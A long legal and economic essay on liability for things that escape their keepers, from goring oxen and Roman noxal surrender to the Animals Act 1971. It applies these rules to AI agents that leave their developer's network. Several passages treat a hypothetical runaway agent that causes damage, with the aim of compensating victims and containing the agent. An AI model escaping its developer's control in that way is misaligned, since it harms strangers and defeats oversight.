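# Liability for autonomous systems that escape their owner's control, from animals and fire to AI agents

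## Who pays when a thing acts on its own

Tort law decides when a person who has suffered harm can make someone else pay for it. Part of it covers things that move, spread or act without anyone steering them, such as cattle, fire, stored water, germs and, more recently, software. Typically, the thing escapes and harms a stranger, and its keeper neither ordered nor wanted the harm. For example, a bull breaks through a sound fence at night and gores a man on the road while its owner is asleep. Either the owner or the injured man must bear the loss, directly or through an insurer, and legal systems have had to choose between them for some four thousand years. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many actions of its own, using tools and computer networks. Legal systems face the same choice when an agent leaves the network on which its developer meant it to stay.

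Laws use different words for the person who was in charge of a dangerous thing, including owner, possessor, occupier and operator. Here, "keeper" means anyone who owns, holds or controls the thing.

### The standards of liability

Under *negligence*, a defendant is liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. A bull's owner, for example, pays if a reasonable farmer would have built a stronger fence. Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays for harm even after taking reasonable care, though some defences remain. A tiger's owner pays even if the cage was sound, but may owe nothing to a visitor who climbed in. *Absolute liability* is strict liability with few or none of the usual defences, so the tiger's owner would pay even if a vandal had cut the bars. *Vicarious liability* makes one person pay for another's wrong, usually an employer for an employee's. A haulage firm, for example,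 pays for the damage when its driver carelessly hits a car on a delivery. Negligence is the ordinary rule. The economist Steven Shavell notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

Whatever the standard, the claimant normally has to show *causation*, meaning that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's act. In Shavell's example, a surgeon who botches an operation owes nothing for the patient's death if the patient would have died even if the operation had gone perfectly. A defendant whose act did cause the loss can still escape liability if the connection is too remote. In one case, a falling tree hit a speeding bus, and the bus company was not liable even though a slower bus would have missed the tree. That outcome may do little harm to incentives, since driving slowly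 does not make a bus less likely to meet a falling tree.

A harm is *foreseeable* if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated that kind of harm. A mine operator who leaves nitroglycerin lying around should expect an explosion, but perhaps not one that starts with a dog drinking the nitroglycerin. Shavell distrusts the foreseeability test because any accident is unforeseeable if it is described in enough detail.

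Courts have decided cases on how specifically the harm had to be foreseeable. *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2020) contrasts two British examples. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), children dropped warning lamps into an open manhole that a worker had left unattended, and the explosion that followed burned them. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns were foreseeable, even if the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cement cover fell into a cauldron of molten liquid and set off an explosion that burned an employee. The Court of Appeal refused the claim because the foreseeable danger was a splash. Huberman considers the choice between these approaches critical for machines that learn. The developer of such a machine foresees that it may do harm nobody programmed, and a court could treat that as enough.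 But usually nobody foresees the particular behaviour that emerges, so a court that required the developer to have foreseen it would usually leave the victim without a remedy.

Tort law also often does not compensate *pure economic loss*, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property. A café that loses a week's trade because a neighbour's fire closed the street may recover nothing. Much of the harm that software can cause is pure economic loss.

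### Care, and how much of the activity there is

The main economic argument for strict liability rests on a distinction in Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Careful drivers still injure some pedestrians, and they injure more the more they drive. Under negligence, a driver who always takes due care pays nothing for those injuries and so has no financial reason to drive less. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident and so has reason both to drive carefully and to skip trips that are worth less than the harm they can be expected to do. Businesses pass the expense on to their customers, so if taxi firms must pay for all their accidents, fares rise and people take fewer taxis.

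Let *x* be the level of care, *y* the amount of activity, *a(x, y)* the injurer's benefit after the cost of care, and *l(x)* the expected harm per unit of activity. The net benefit to society is *a(x, y) − y·l(x)*. Under strict liability this is also the injurer's own profit, so the injurer's best choice is also the best choice for society. Under negligence, an injurer who has met the required standard of care owes no damages, so their profit is *a(x, y)* and they keep adding activity until one more unit brings them no benefit.

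A hypothetical keeper earns $30,000 a year from dangerous animals. Each year there is a 5% chance that they escape and do $1 million of harm, an expected loss of $50,000. A fence costing $20,000 a year cuts the chance to 2% and the expected loss to $20,000. Because the fence prevents $30,000 of expected harm, more than it costs, a court would presumably find a keeper without one negligent. Under negligence, the keeper therefore builds the fence, owes nothing if the animals escape anyway, and nets $10,000 a year. The victims bear the remaining $20,000 of expected loss. Counting that loss, the business costs $40,000 a year and earns only $30,000, so it should not exist. Under strict liability, the keeper would lose $10,000 a year even with the fence, and so would close the business.

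Courts could in principle reach the same result by calling it negligent to keep the animals at all, but Shavell doubts that they can generally do this competently. A judge can tell whether a fence was adequate, but would need to know far more to say how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce. The negligence rule has the same weakness for anything else that the standard of care leaves out. One of Shavell's examples is research into safety technology, in which a firm under a negligence rule will invest too little.

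Victims also choose how much to expose themselves to risk, and under strict liability a careful pedestrian recovers every loss and so has no reason to walk less. Both sides would choose the right level of activity only if each bore the whole loss, and Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can achieve this. Strict liability is therefore the better rule where limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. Shavell thinks this helps explain why strict liability survives for wild animals and for activities that remain very risky even with reasonable care, which American law once called ultrahazardous and now calls abnormally dangerous. Keeping a tiger is unusual and easy to single out, unlike walking down the street where it is kept.

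American courts generally require an activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous before they impose strict liability. Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) rejects the requirement that it be uncommon. The 1980 model gives that requirement little support beyond convenience. Courts can identify a distinctive activity more easily, but the amount of activity matters most when a common activity injures many people. Shavell concedes that the model also doesn't explain why negligence dominates in practice. Litigation costs might be part of the explanation. Estimates in Shavell's 2005 survey put the cost of running the liability system at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Strict liability could raise or lower these costs, because it brings more claims but each is likely to be cheaper without a dispute over whether the defendant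 took enough care.

### Keepers who cannot pay

Now suppose the keeper has only $200,000 and cannot pay the full $1 million. An escape then costs the keeper $200,000, whatever harm it does. Without the fence, the keeper faces an expected penalty of $10,000 and nets $20,000. Under strict liability, building the fence cuts the expected penalty to $4,000 but costs $20,000, which leaves $6,000. The keeper therefore stays in business without the fence, which is the worst available outcome for the neighbours, and a negligence rule does no better.

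| Keeper's expected yearly result | Negligence, full harm payable | Strict liability, full harm payable | Negligence, $200,000 of assets | Strict liability, $200,000 of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | $10,000 | −$10,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| No fence | −$20,000 | −$20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Stop | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it would owe. Liability deters such a party less, and Shavell (1986) analysed the effects in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. An electric utility worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can lose at most $100 million.

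The paper also proves that as keepers' assets fall, negligence preserves their incentive to take care better than strict liability does. Due care removes liability altogether under negligence, but only makes it less likely under strict liability. For example, under negligence, a keeper with $500,000 nets $10,000 with the fence and $5,000 without it, so the keeper builds it. Under strict liability, the same keeper nets nothing with the fence and still nets $5,000 without it, so the keeper does not build it. Strict liability is thus weakest against keepers with little money, unless someone with more money covers their liability.

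Compulsory insurance is one way to arrange that, and reactor operators and motorists already have to carry it. Poor keepers will not buy full cover voluntarily, because 70% of the premium on a $100,000 policy would go toward losses that a person with $30,000 would never have to pay. If the law requires insurance, keepers pay for the expected harm through their premiums, and the keeper in the fence example again stops. It is less certain that insurance also makes keepers careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care where insurers can observe it and to weaken care where they cannot.

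Insurance gives the keeper a reason to build the fence only if the insurer can inspect it. Suppose the animals earn $80,000 instead of $30,000, and an insurer who can inspect the fence charges $20,000 with it and $50,000 without. The keeper builds the fence for $20,000 and nets $40,000, compared with $30,000 without it. An insurer who cannot inspect charges $50,000 either way, so the keeper who builds the fence loses its full cost. Whether insurance encourages AI developers to contain their systems will likewise depend largely on whether insurers can tell a well-contained system from a badly contained one.

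The other remedies in Shavell's 1986 paper also have defects. A minimum-asset rule excludes some operators who could pay for the harm they should expect to cause, though not for the worst case. Vicarious liability helps if the richer party can control the poorer one. Safety regulation directly requires keepers to take precautions, but it does not make them pay for the harm that remains, and it is only as good as the rules the regulator can write. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose, but they place a heavy burden on society.

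*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) applies the same analysis to AI. It concludes that damages may deter too little if AI develops in ways its designers did not intend, and that the answer is safety regulation in advance. That is a fair inference from the judgment-proof problem, but a regulator will struggle to write rules against hazards that nobody has contemplated.

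### Making a careful person pay

Many tort theorists dislike treating damages as a price. They see tort law as corrective justice, in which the wrongdoer repairs the wrong for the victim. On that view, strict liability looks unfair because it takes money from someone who behaved reasonably. *Just Strict Liability* (Tilley 2022) quotes two leading theorists, John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, admitting in 2010 that strict liability does not fit a law of wrongs.

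Goldberg, Zipursky and others have since tried to make strict liability fit their theories. Goldberg and Zipursky now argue that people who impose well-known and substantial risks on others owe them recourse when the risk results in harm. Gregory Keating says the injustice is leaving the victim with the cost. John Gardner thinks strict liability is defensible if people have fair warning that an activity carries it. Tilley objects that none of them says which activities qualify.

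Tilley argues that even a careful keeper has done something wrong. People avoid hurting one another by noticing who is nearby, working out what that person is likely to do and adjusting in time. Someone who hands a task to a thing that can do none of this has given up the chance to avoid hurting the people it meets. Tilley counts that as a wrong even when the choice was reasonable and usually safe. Dynamite and water from a burst reservoir, for example, cannot notice a passer-by or turn aside. Part of the reason for holding a guard dog's owner strictly liable is that the dog replaces a watchman, whereas a pet replaces nobody and its owner is generally liable only for negligence.

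The same reasoning explains why early twentieth-century judges refused to treat cars like dynamite, since a driver remained in control. Tilley applies it to AI, arguing that negligence still governs a driver who is assisted by software, while a company that runs a fully driverless car should be strictly liable. Even then, negligence applies again if the community has embraced the technology and commonly uses it, but Tilley warns that wide use of AI is poor evidence of consent when pedestrians and criminal suspects cannot opt out.

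The premise that algorithms cannot put people in context is harder to defend now than it was in 2022. Unlike dynamite, an AI agent can read a warning, work out whose computer it has reached and stop. Tilley can reply that driverless cars may turn out safer than human drivers, but that those who deploy them will still have given up personal control. The argument then rests entirely on the idea that care must come from a human being, which a pedestrian who would rather meet the safer car has little reason to accept.

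### What a rule has to settle

Whichever justification one prefers, a rule for things that escape has to answer five questions.

1. What triggers liability: the harm alone, a danger the keeper knew of, or a failure of care?
2. Who pays: the owner, the person in control at the time, the maker, an employer or an insurer?
3. Does liability survive the escape, once the thing has travelled, multiplied or come under someone else's control?
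4. What limits and defences apply, such as a cap on damages, the victim's own fault or the exclusion of pure economic loss?
5. What containment duty comes with the thing, meaning a legal duty to keep it confined, whether a statute, a licence or the threat of damages creates that duty?

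## The goring ox and the offending slave in ancient law

The oldest surviving answers to these questions concern oxen. Farmers in ancient Mesopotamia ploughed with oxen and drove them through places where other people lived and worked, and sometimes an ox gored someone. The Laws of Eshnunna, a kingdom east of the Tigris, and the laws of Hammurabi, the Babylonian king who conquered it, both date from around the eighteenth century BC. The ox rules in the biblical book of Exodus are later. Reuven Yaron, in *The Goring Ox in Near Eastern Laws* (1966), argues that these texts are actually linked rather than merely similar.

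### What a warning changed

At Eshnunna, when one ox killed another, the two owners divided the price of the live ox and the carcass. When an ox killed a person, its owner was liable only if the authorities of the city ward had told him that the ox was a gorer and he had not guarded it. He then paid 40 shekels of silver for a free man and 15 for a slave. A hired labourer earned one shekel a month plus food, so 40 shekels was more than three years' wages. The penalty for biting off a man's nose was higher, at 60 shekels. The rule for oxen that killed people also covered vicious dogs and walls about to collapse, except that the owner of a wall faced a capital case.

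Under Hammurabi's laws, a first killing by an ox that had given no warning "has no remedy", as Johns (1903) translates it in *The Oldest Code of Laws in the World*. Once the ox had shown its vice, an owner who neither blunted its horns nor shut it up owed 30 shekels if it killed a man of gentle birth and 20 if it killed a servant.

Exodus 21 is harsher, in the translation given by Intertextual Bible's *Texts in Conversation*. The community stones any ox that kills a person, and nobody may eat the meat. An owner who had no warning about the ox is otherwise free of blame, but one who was warned and took no precautions faces death or whatever ransom is set.

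| | Eshnunna | Hammurabi | Exodus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ox with no record kills an ox | Owners split the live ox's price and the carcass | No rule | Owners split the live ox's price and the carcass |
| Known gorer kills an ox | No separate rule | No rule | Owner replaces the ox and keeps the carcass |
| Ox with no record kills a free person | No rule | Nothing owed | Owner loses the ox |
| Known gorer kills a free person | 40 shekels | 30 shekels | Owner loses the ox and faces death or a ransom |
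| Ox kills a slave | 15 shekels after a warning | 20 shekels after a warning | 30 shekels, and the owner loses the ox |

Only Exodus required the ox's death. Some scholars take this as the execution of a murderer, and others as a sign that Israelite religion set human life above property. Jackson (1974), in *The Goring Ox Again*, rejects both readings. Biblical law left the killing of a murderer to the victim's family, whereas stoning was done by a crowd, often a frightened one, and let people kill the animal without going near it. Jackson suspects that the rule goes back to semi-nomadic camps, where people would have been content to drive the ox into the desert. Rabbis later required a trial before a court of 23 judges, who were to acquit an ox that had crushed someone while scratching itself against a wall.

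What a warned owner had to do is less clear. The usual translation of Exodus blames the owner for not guarding the ox. Jackson doubts that this was the original duty, because an ox locked in its stall cannot plough and one guard cannot control a vicious ox. The ancient Greek translation has "destroy" where the Hebrew has "guard", and the Hebrew verbs for these differ by one letter. If the Greek version preserves the original, an owner who learned that an ox gored was supposed to slaughter it, and could keep the meat and hide. One variant reading is weak evidence, but at least one early rabbi, Eliezer, also held that slaughtering such an ox was the only adequate way to guard it.

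### Half from the ox, all from the owner

The Mishnah, the collection of Jewish law completed around 200 AD, turned the biblical verses about oxen into a general scheme. Sefaria's *Mishnat Bava Kama* sets out the main passages. An ox with no record of goring is *tam*, or harmless, and its owner pays half the damage "from its own body", so the victim can claim only against the ox itself. An ox with a record is *mu'ad*, or known, and its owner pays the whole damage from the best of their other property.

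If an ox worth 200 zuz (a zuz is a silver coin) kills another ox worth 200, and the carcass is worth 50, the loss is 150. The goring ox's owner owes 75 if it was harmless until then, or 150 if it was a known gorer. If the goring ox were instead worth only 60, the owner of a previously harmless ox could hand it over and owe nothing more, so the victim would get 60 instead of 75. The owner of a known gorer would still owe 150.

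When the two oxen are of equal value, paying half the damage gives the same result as the split in Exodus. If each ox was worth 200 and the carcass is worth 50, each owner ends up with half the live ox and half the carcass, worth 125 together, and so loses 75. If the goring ox had been worth 600, a literal split would have given the dead ox's owner 325 for an animal worth 200. The Mishnah avoids this result by applying the verse only to oxen of equal value.

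Witnesses established an ox's record. Rabbi Judah required testimony about three days of goring, and counted the ox harmless again after three days without any. Rabbi Meir required testimony on three occasions, and counted the ox harmless again once children could handle it. Wolves, lions, bears, leopards and snakes were considered dangerous from the start, without any testimony, although one rabbi made an exception for tame animals other than snakes. Every ox was also known to eat vegetables and break things underfoot, so its owner paid in full the first time it did either on someone else's land. The lower tier covered only behaviour that an owner had no particular reason to expect, such as goring, kicking or eating clothes.

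This is an early example of *graduated liability*, in which the standard or amount of liability rises with the known danger of the thing or with the keeper's conduct. The rabbis disagreed about whether proper restraint excused the owner. If an owner had properly tied up the ox or shut it in and it still got out, Rabbi Meir held the owner liable whatever the ox's record. Rabbi Judah held the owner liable if the ox had no record of goring, but excused the owner of a known gorer, because Exodus blames that owner only for failing to guard the ox. In modern terms, Meir's rule is strict liability, while Judah's is close to negligence for known gorers, the animals that later legal systems would treat most strictly.

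### Paying or handing over the offender

Roman law extended the idea that the offender's own value limits the claim, first of all to human beings. When an enslaved person committed a wrong such as theft, the victim brought a *noxal action* against the owner, who could either pay the ordinary damages or hand the offender over. W. W. Buckland, in *The Slave as Man* (1908, reissued 2010), traces this choice to private vengeance. Money was at first the agreed price for giving up revenge, and only later became something the victim could demand. Fathers could hand over their children in the same way. Amabile (2023), in *'Actionem resuscitari'. Note sulla 'noxa' in Gaio*, quotes the reason the jurist Gaius gave in the second century, that it would be unjust for owners or parents to lose more than the offenders' own bodies because of the wickedness of their slaves or children.

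Gaius was thinking about fairness to owners. Slavery was a monstrous injustice to enslaved people, and noxal surrender added to it. An owner could settle a debt by handing over a person, whom the injured party could then put to work or take revenge on.

The cap did not protect an owner who knew of the wrong and could have prevented it. That owner owed full damages and could not surrender the offender instead. If the owner sold the offender, liability passed to the buyer. If the owner freed the offender, the victim sued the freed person directly.

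The equivalent action for animals was called *pauperies* and went back to the Twelve Tables, Rome's first written laws, of about 450 BC. The owner of a horse that kicked or an ox that gored had to pay for the damage or give up the animal. Provocation could defeat a claim. In a passage that Yaron quotes, the jurist Quintus Mucius considers two rams or two bulls that fight until one dies, and says the dead animal's owner has no claim if that animal attacked first.

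Pauperies applied only when an animal behaved in a way unnatural for its kind, so it did not cover wild animals. *The Institutes of Justinian*, a sixth-century textbook translated by Moyle (1913), gives the example of a bear that escapes and hurts someone. The victim cannot sue the former owner under this action, because ownership of a wild animal ends when it escapes.

The aediles, the magistrates in charge of Rome's streets and markets, closed part of that gap. Their edict forbade people to keep dogs, boars, wolves, bears or lions near a public way in a manner that could cause harm. A keeper who broke the rule owed 200 solidi (gold coins) if the animal killed a free person, whatever the judge thought fair if it injured one, and double the loss for other damage. None of these sums depended on the animal's value. Liability arose from where and how someone kept the animal, which a passer-by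 could see and report before it did any harm.

Capping liability at the offender's value also weakens the keeper's incentive to prevent harm. A keeper who may hand over the animals can lose no more than they are worth, however much harm they do, so even a rich keeper may have as little reason to build a good fence as Shavell's keeper who cannot pay.

### The slave's fund

Roman owners also wanted the people they enslaved to run shops, ships and workshops, but nobody would do business with a slave whose bargains could not be enforced. Roman law addressed this through the *peculium*, a fund that the slave managed and the owner legally owned. According to *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), the owner owed the whole debt if the slave had acted on the owner's orders, but no more than the fund was worth if the slave had simply been managing it. In valuing the fund, the owner could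 first deduct whatever the slave owed to the owner.

The arrangement resembles a limited company, and it worked for similar reasons. A wine merchant could ask about the fund before giving credit, charge more if it looked small, or insist that the owner authorize the deal. The victim of a theft could do none of these things, and Roman law handled theft and other wrongs through the noxal action instead of the fund.

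### Deodand and the railways

English law kept a similar rule into the nineteenth century. From the Middle Ages, an animal or object that caused a person's death was forfeit to the Crown as a *deodand*, from the Latin for a thing "to be given to God". According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), people sometimes believed that such objects held evil spirits. A coroner's jury valued the animal or object, and the owner usually paid that sum instead of giving it up. The rule applied however careful the owner had been, and the dead person's family had no right to the money.

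Juries had long kept the forfeitures known as deodands small. When passengers began dying in accidents involving trains, which were worth far more than carts, juries used deodands to punish the railway companies. After a Great Western train ran into a landslip at Sonning on Christmas Eve 1841, killing several passengers, a jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and its trucks. The victims' families could not sue, because the common law gave nobody a claim for another person's death.

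Parliament dealt with both problems in 1846. One Act abolished deodands. Another, the first Fatal Accidents Act, let close relatives claim for their loss if the victim could have sued had they survived, which usually meant proving negligence. Families gained a remedy based on their loss rather than the locomotive's value, and railway companies escaped a crude form of strict liability. Parliament could instead have kept strict liability and redirected the money to the families.

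### Funds and personhood for machines

Several scholars have applied ideas from Roman law to software. The best-known proposal is the "digital peculium", which the legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo developed in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). A robot that makes contracts would have a fund attached to it, and people who dealt with the robot could recover from that fund but not from the owner's other property.

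This is sensible for contracts. An AI agent that buys supplies could have a visible balance, and a seller could refuse to trade beyond it. It gives much less protection to a stranger whose computers an agent has entered, because the stranger never chose to deal with the agent and never saw the balance. The owner also decides how much to put in, and has good reason to put in little. A law could set the amount high enough to cover the likely harm, but that would be a minimum-asset rule or compulsory insurance, and attaching it to the machine would not make it work better.

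In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as a long-term possibility, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, the Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. Mukherjee and Chang note that Idaho and Utah have since prohibited legal personality for AI by statute.

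Treating a robot as a legal person is problematic because the robot would own only what somebody gave it. Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person that the debate often conflates: humans, whom the law recognises, and corporations, which it creates to arrange liability among people. A robot of the corporate kind pays its victims with money from its developer, owner or insurer. If they supply enough, the victim could have claimed from them directly. If they do not, the law has created a defendant that cannot pay damages, and perhaps protected the people behind it from liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant pressed this objection in 2017.

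Alexander and colleagues still expect that treating very advanced systems as mere objects will strain other parts of the law, such as inheritance and marriage, once people form attachments to them. That argument concerns what the systems might one day be owed. Mukherjee and Chang's approach is more useful for compensation, because it leaves AI as property and uses its observable features, including its safety architecture, as evidence about the people who built and deployed it. A Babylonian court that looked at whether an owner had blunted his ox's horns was using evidence in much the same way.

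Other scholars object to the Roman model because it comes from the law of slavery. Bryson, a computer scientist, titled a 2010 essay "Robots Should Be Slaves", meaning that people should own robots and answer for them. She later regretted the word "slaves" because readers could not separate it from human history. The philosopher David Gunkel worries that commanding servants that talk like human beings may coarsen the people who give the orders. The comparison with slaves also adds little, because the law of oxen supplies the same rule of surrender without the history if AI systems have no interests, and slave law would be a very poor guide if they turn out to have some.

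### Handing over or deleting an AI system

Noxal surrender could compensate victims because the offender had a market value and existed in only one place, neither of which is true of an AI system. A farmer who handed over an ox no longer had it, and the neighbour could plough with it or eat it.

Suppose that an agent which costs $200 to run does $5 million of damage, and that the model behind it is worth $2 billion to its developer. If the "offender" is that one run of the agent, the developer can surrender something worthless and owe nothing more. If the offender is the model, the developer will pay the $5 million instead. The right of surrender therefore either wipes out the claim or has no effect, depending on a definition unrelated to the harm. A developer allowed to hand over a copy would keep the original and lose little. The victim would receive a system that has just proved dangerous,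 probably without the computers to run it or the means to contain it, and the obvious choice would be to sell it.

Deletion is closer to stoning the ox. It pays the victim nothing but protects everyone else, provided no copy survives. Deleting every copy may be feasible if the model has never left its developer's servers, but not if thousands of people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that training produces. Deleting a model too soon could also destroy evidence the victim needs. As a penalty, deletion has the same fault as the deodand, because the developer loses the full value of the model however large or small the harm was.

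The two-tier rule adapts better. Each ox had its own record, but a thousand copies of a model share one, so what one copy does is a warning about all of them. The rule is harder to apply when the developer retrains the model after an incident and says that the fault is gone. Courts would then need a test for when a known danger has ended, like Judah's three days without goring or Meir's test of whether children could touch the ox safely, and would have to decide whether the developer may run it.

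## Wild and domestic animals in modern law

English common law, which judges develop case by case, also sorted animals by what their keepers could expect of them. The keeper of a wild animal, such as a lion or a monkey, was strictly liable for the harm it did. The keeper of a domestic animal, such as a dog or a horse, was strictly liable only if they knew that this particular animal tended to do that kind of harm. Lawyers called the rule *scienter*, Latin for "knowingly". Mulheron explains in *Liability for animals* (2016) that the rule rested on knowledge in both cases. Courts presumed that anyone who kept a wild animal knew it was dangerous, and did not let the keeper prove otherwise. For a domestic animal, the victim had to prove that the keeper actually knew of its tendency, though in one case a nine-year-old girl's knowledge was enough to make her father liable.

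The rule took its modern form in *May v Burdett* (1846), after a monkey bit a woman. She alleged that the keeper knew the monkey was vicious, but not that he had been careless, and he argued that she had to allege both. The court held that keeping an animal while knowing it would attack people was itself the wrong, so she did not have to show that he had secured it carelessly. In *Filburn v People's Palace* (1890), an elephant on show attacked a man. The owners were liable even though they did not know that this elephant was dangerous, because the court treated all elephants as dangerous.

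In *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957), the Queen's Bench Division held a circus liable for injuries caused by its tame Burmese elephant, even though a third party had set off the accident. A married couple had a booth at a funfair that the circus's elephants walked past. Someone else brought a dog into the booth, although the circus had banned dogs. The dog upset the elephant, which knocked the booth down and injured the wife. The judge considered how dangerous elephants are as a species and ignored this one's training and temperament.

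Sorting by species also produced some strange results. In 1940 a court refused damages to a zoo visitor whose hand was crushed by a camel he was feeding apples. The court classed the camel as domestic because expert witnesses testified that camels everywhere work for human beings, and the zoo did not know that it had bitten anyone before. Farmers were also exempt from liability when their animals strayed onto a highway, even if a broken fence was to blame. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, pointed out that a farmer had to pay if his cattle ate a neighbour's crops but not if they caused a bus crash that killed 20 people.

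### The Animals Act step by step

Parliament replaced these rules for England and Wales with the *Animals Act 1971*. A court first asks whether the animal belongs to a *dangerous species*. The species must not be commonly domesticated in the British Islands. Its adults must also be likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or any damage they cause must be likely to be severe. A tiger meets both parts of the test and a horse fails the first. A camel would now probably count as dangerous, since few people in Britain keep one.

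The keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes. Precautions make no difference, and neither does the keeper's ignorance of the danger. For every other animal, the victim must prove three things:

1. The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it.
2. That likelihood came from characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
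3. The keeper knew of those characteristics, or an employee in charge of the animal did, or a child under 16 in the keeper's household who was also a keeper.

Courts have read the first condition generously. "Likely" means only that someone could reasonably expect the damage, and a large animal usually meets the condition by its weight alone. However, the answer can depend on how a judge phrases the question. A rider who falls on a hard road under the horse is likely to be severely injured, but most people who fall off horses are not. Shavell raised the same difficulty about foreseeability, and one judge remarked in 2012 that no court had yet addressed it directly.

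The second condition covers permanent oddities, such as a horse's dread of farm machinery or a dog's habit of attacking people carrying handbags. It also covers behaviour that is normal for the species only at certain times, such as a bitch biting to protect her pups.

The keeper is not liable if the damage was wholly the victim's own fault or if the victim voluntarily accepted the risk, though a worker does not accept a risk merely because it comes with the job. Partial fault reduces the damages. A trespasser has no claim unless the keeper unreasonably used the animal as a guard. In *Cummings v Granger* (1977), an untrained Alsatian that roamed a London scrapyard at night bit a woman who had entered knowing about the dog. She proved all three conditions but lost because she was trespassing and had accepted the risk. The Act contains no general defence for the acts of strangers, so a case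 like *Behrens* would probably end the same way today.

A keeper who loses an animal also remains liable for it until someone else becomes its keeper, unlike the Roman owner of an escaped bear (animals that return to the wild raise further problems, discussed below under things that multiply). Someone who catches a stray to prevent damage or to return it does not become its keeper, and so does not take on a keeper's liability. A landholder who detains straying livestock can sell it after 14 days, deduct what its keeper owes and hand over the rest. A law for AI agents would need a similar protection for a security firm that isolates a runaway agent to study or stop it.

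### Horses that bolted

The leading case on the three conditions is the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). One night in August 1996, a hotel manager was driving home along a main road in Devon when a horse ran into his car and seriously injured him. The horse and two others had stampeded out of a field about a mile away after something terrified them, though nobody found out what. They had pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one, then run up a track and along a minor road. The trial judge found that the keepers had not been negligent in fencing the field, and the driver did not appeal on that point.

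The outcome then depended on the second condition. Horses do not normally smash through fences unless they are frightened. The keepers argued that their horses had behaved as any others would have in the circumstances, and so had no unusual characteristic. The Law Lords rejected this argument by three votes to two, because horses bolt only in particular circumstances and the Act's wording covers such behaviour. The keepers therefore had to pay, although they had done nothing wrong and their horses were ordinary.

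Lord Nicholls, in the majority, thought there were policy arguments on both sides. People who choose to keep an animal they know can be dangerous should arguably bear the risk, but the ordinary risks of common animals might be ones that everyone has to accept. He left that choice to Parliament and decided the case on the statute's wording, which is awkward because the statute is so badly drafted. The Law Commission had proposed a simpler version, set out in the Court of Appeal's *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001), with no separate condition about what is normal for the species. Parliament added that condition, and judges have since called the drafting "grotesque" and "opaque".

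The main objection to the decision is that it makes the second condition exclude almost no cases, since one can usually describe circumstances in which an animal's species behaves as the animal did. Lord Scott, dissenting, would have limited strict liability to animals with abnormal characteristics that their keepers knew about, and left normal behaviour to negligence. In 2012 the Court of Appeal judges in *Turnbull v Warrener* expressed sympathy for that view. The condition still excludes some accidents. If a cow stumbles and falls on someone, the keeper is not strictly liable, because weight is normal in all cows at all times and stumbling is not a characteristic.

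The third condition has also become easier to prove. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), a docile horse reared and fell on the 17-year-old trainee riding it. The horse had never reared before, but the yard's owner knew that horses in general rear when a rider cannot handle them, and the court held that this knowledge was enough. Claims fail when even the species is not known for the behaviour. In *McKenny v Foster* (2008), a cow separated from her calf climbed a high gate, jumped a 12-foot cattle grid and was then hit by a car on the road. Her keeper was not liable because nobody knew that cows could do that.

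Shavell's argument about activity levels supports strict liability more strongly in *Mirvahedy* than in the riding cases. A driver can do little about horses in nearby fields, whereas their keepers decide how many to keep and how close to a main road. A rider has chosen the activity that caused the injury, and making someone else pay gives the rider no reason to ride less. The defence of accepted risk defeats some of these claims, but not those of riders who are at work.

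### The same accident in other countries

American law keeps the old distinction but states it more clearly. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Section 21 makes keepers strictly liable for physical harm done by animals, other than dogs and cats, that intrude on someone else's land. Section 22 makes them strictly liable for physical harm done by wild animals. Section 23 does the same for any other animal with a dangerous tendency that is abnormal for its category, if the keeper knew or had reason to know of it. This is close to Lord Scott's reading of the English Act, except that under the Act the keeper must actually have known of the tendency.

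Most American states have a stricter rule for dogs. California's statute, for example, makes the owner liable if the dog bites someone who is in a public place or lawfully in a private one, even if the dog had never been vicious before. Such statutes abolish the "one free bite" rule, under which an owner who had no warning that a dog was dangerous was not liable for its first attack.

Article 1243 of the French Civil Code applies the same rule to wild and domestic animals. The owner, or whoever is using the animal, is responsible for the damage it causes, whether it was in their custody or had strayed or escaped. French courts do not accept proof of care as a defence. To avoid liability, the owner or user must show that the victim was at fault or that the damage was caused by an outside event nobody could have foreseen or resisted.

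Section 833 of the German Civil Code also imposes strict liability for every animal, but since 1908 it has made an exception for domestic animals that serve their keeper's occupation or livelihood. A farmer whose cow causes an accident escapes liability by proving that they supervised it with reasonable care, or that the accident would have happened anyway, but a family has no such defence for an accident caused by its pet dog.

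| | Wild animal | Domestic animal with no bad record | Frightened horses that escape a properly fenced field and hit a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Strict liability for dangerous species | Strict liability if the keeper knew that the species behaves that way in such circumstances | Keeper pays |
| *Restatement (Third)* | Strict liability | Negligence, except for intrusion on land and, in most states, dog bites | Driver bears the loss |
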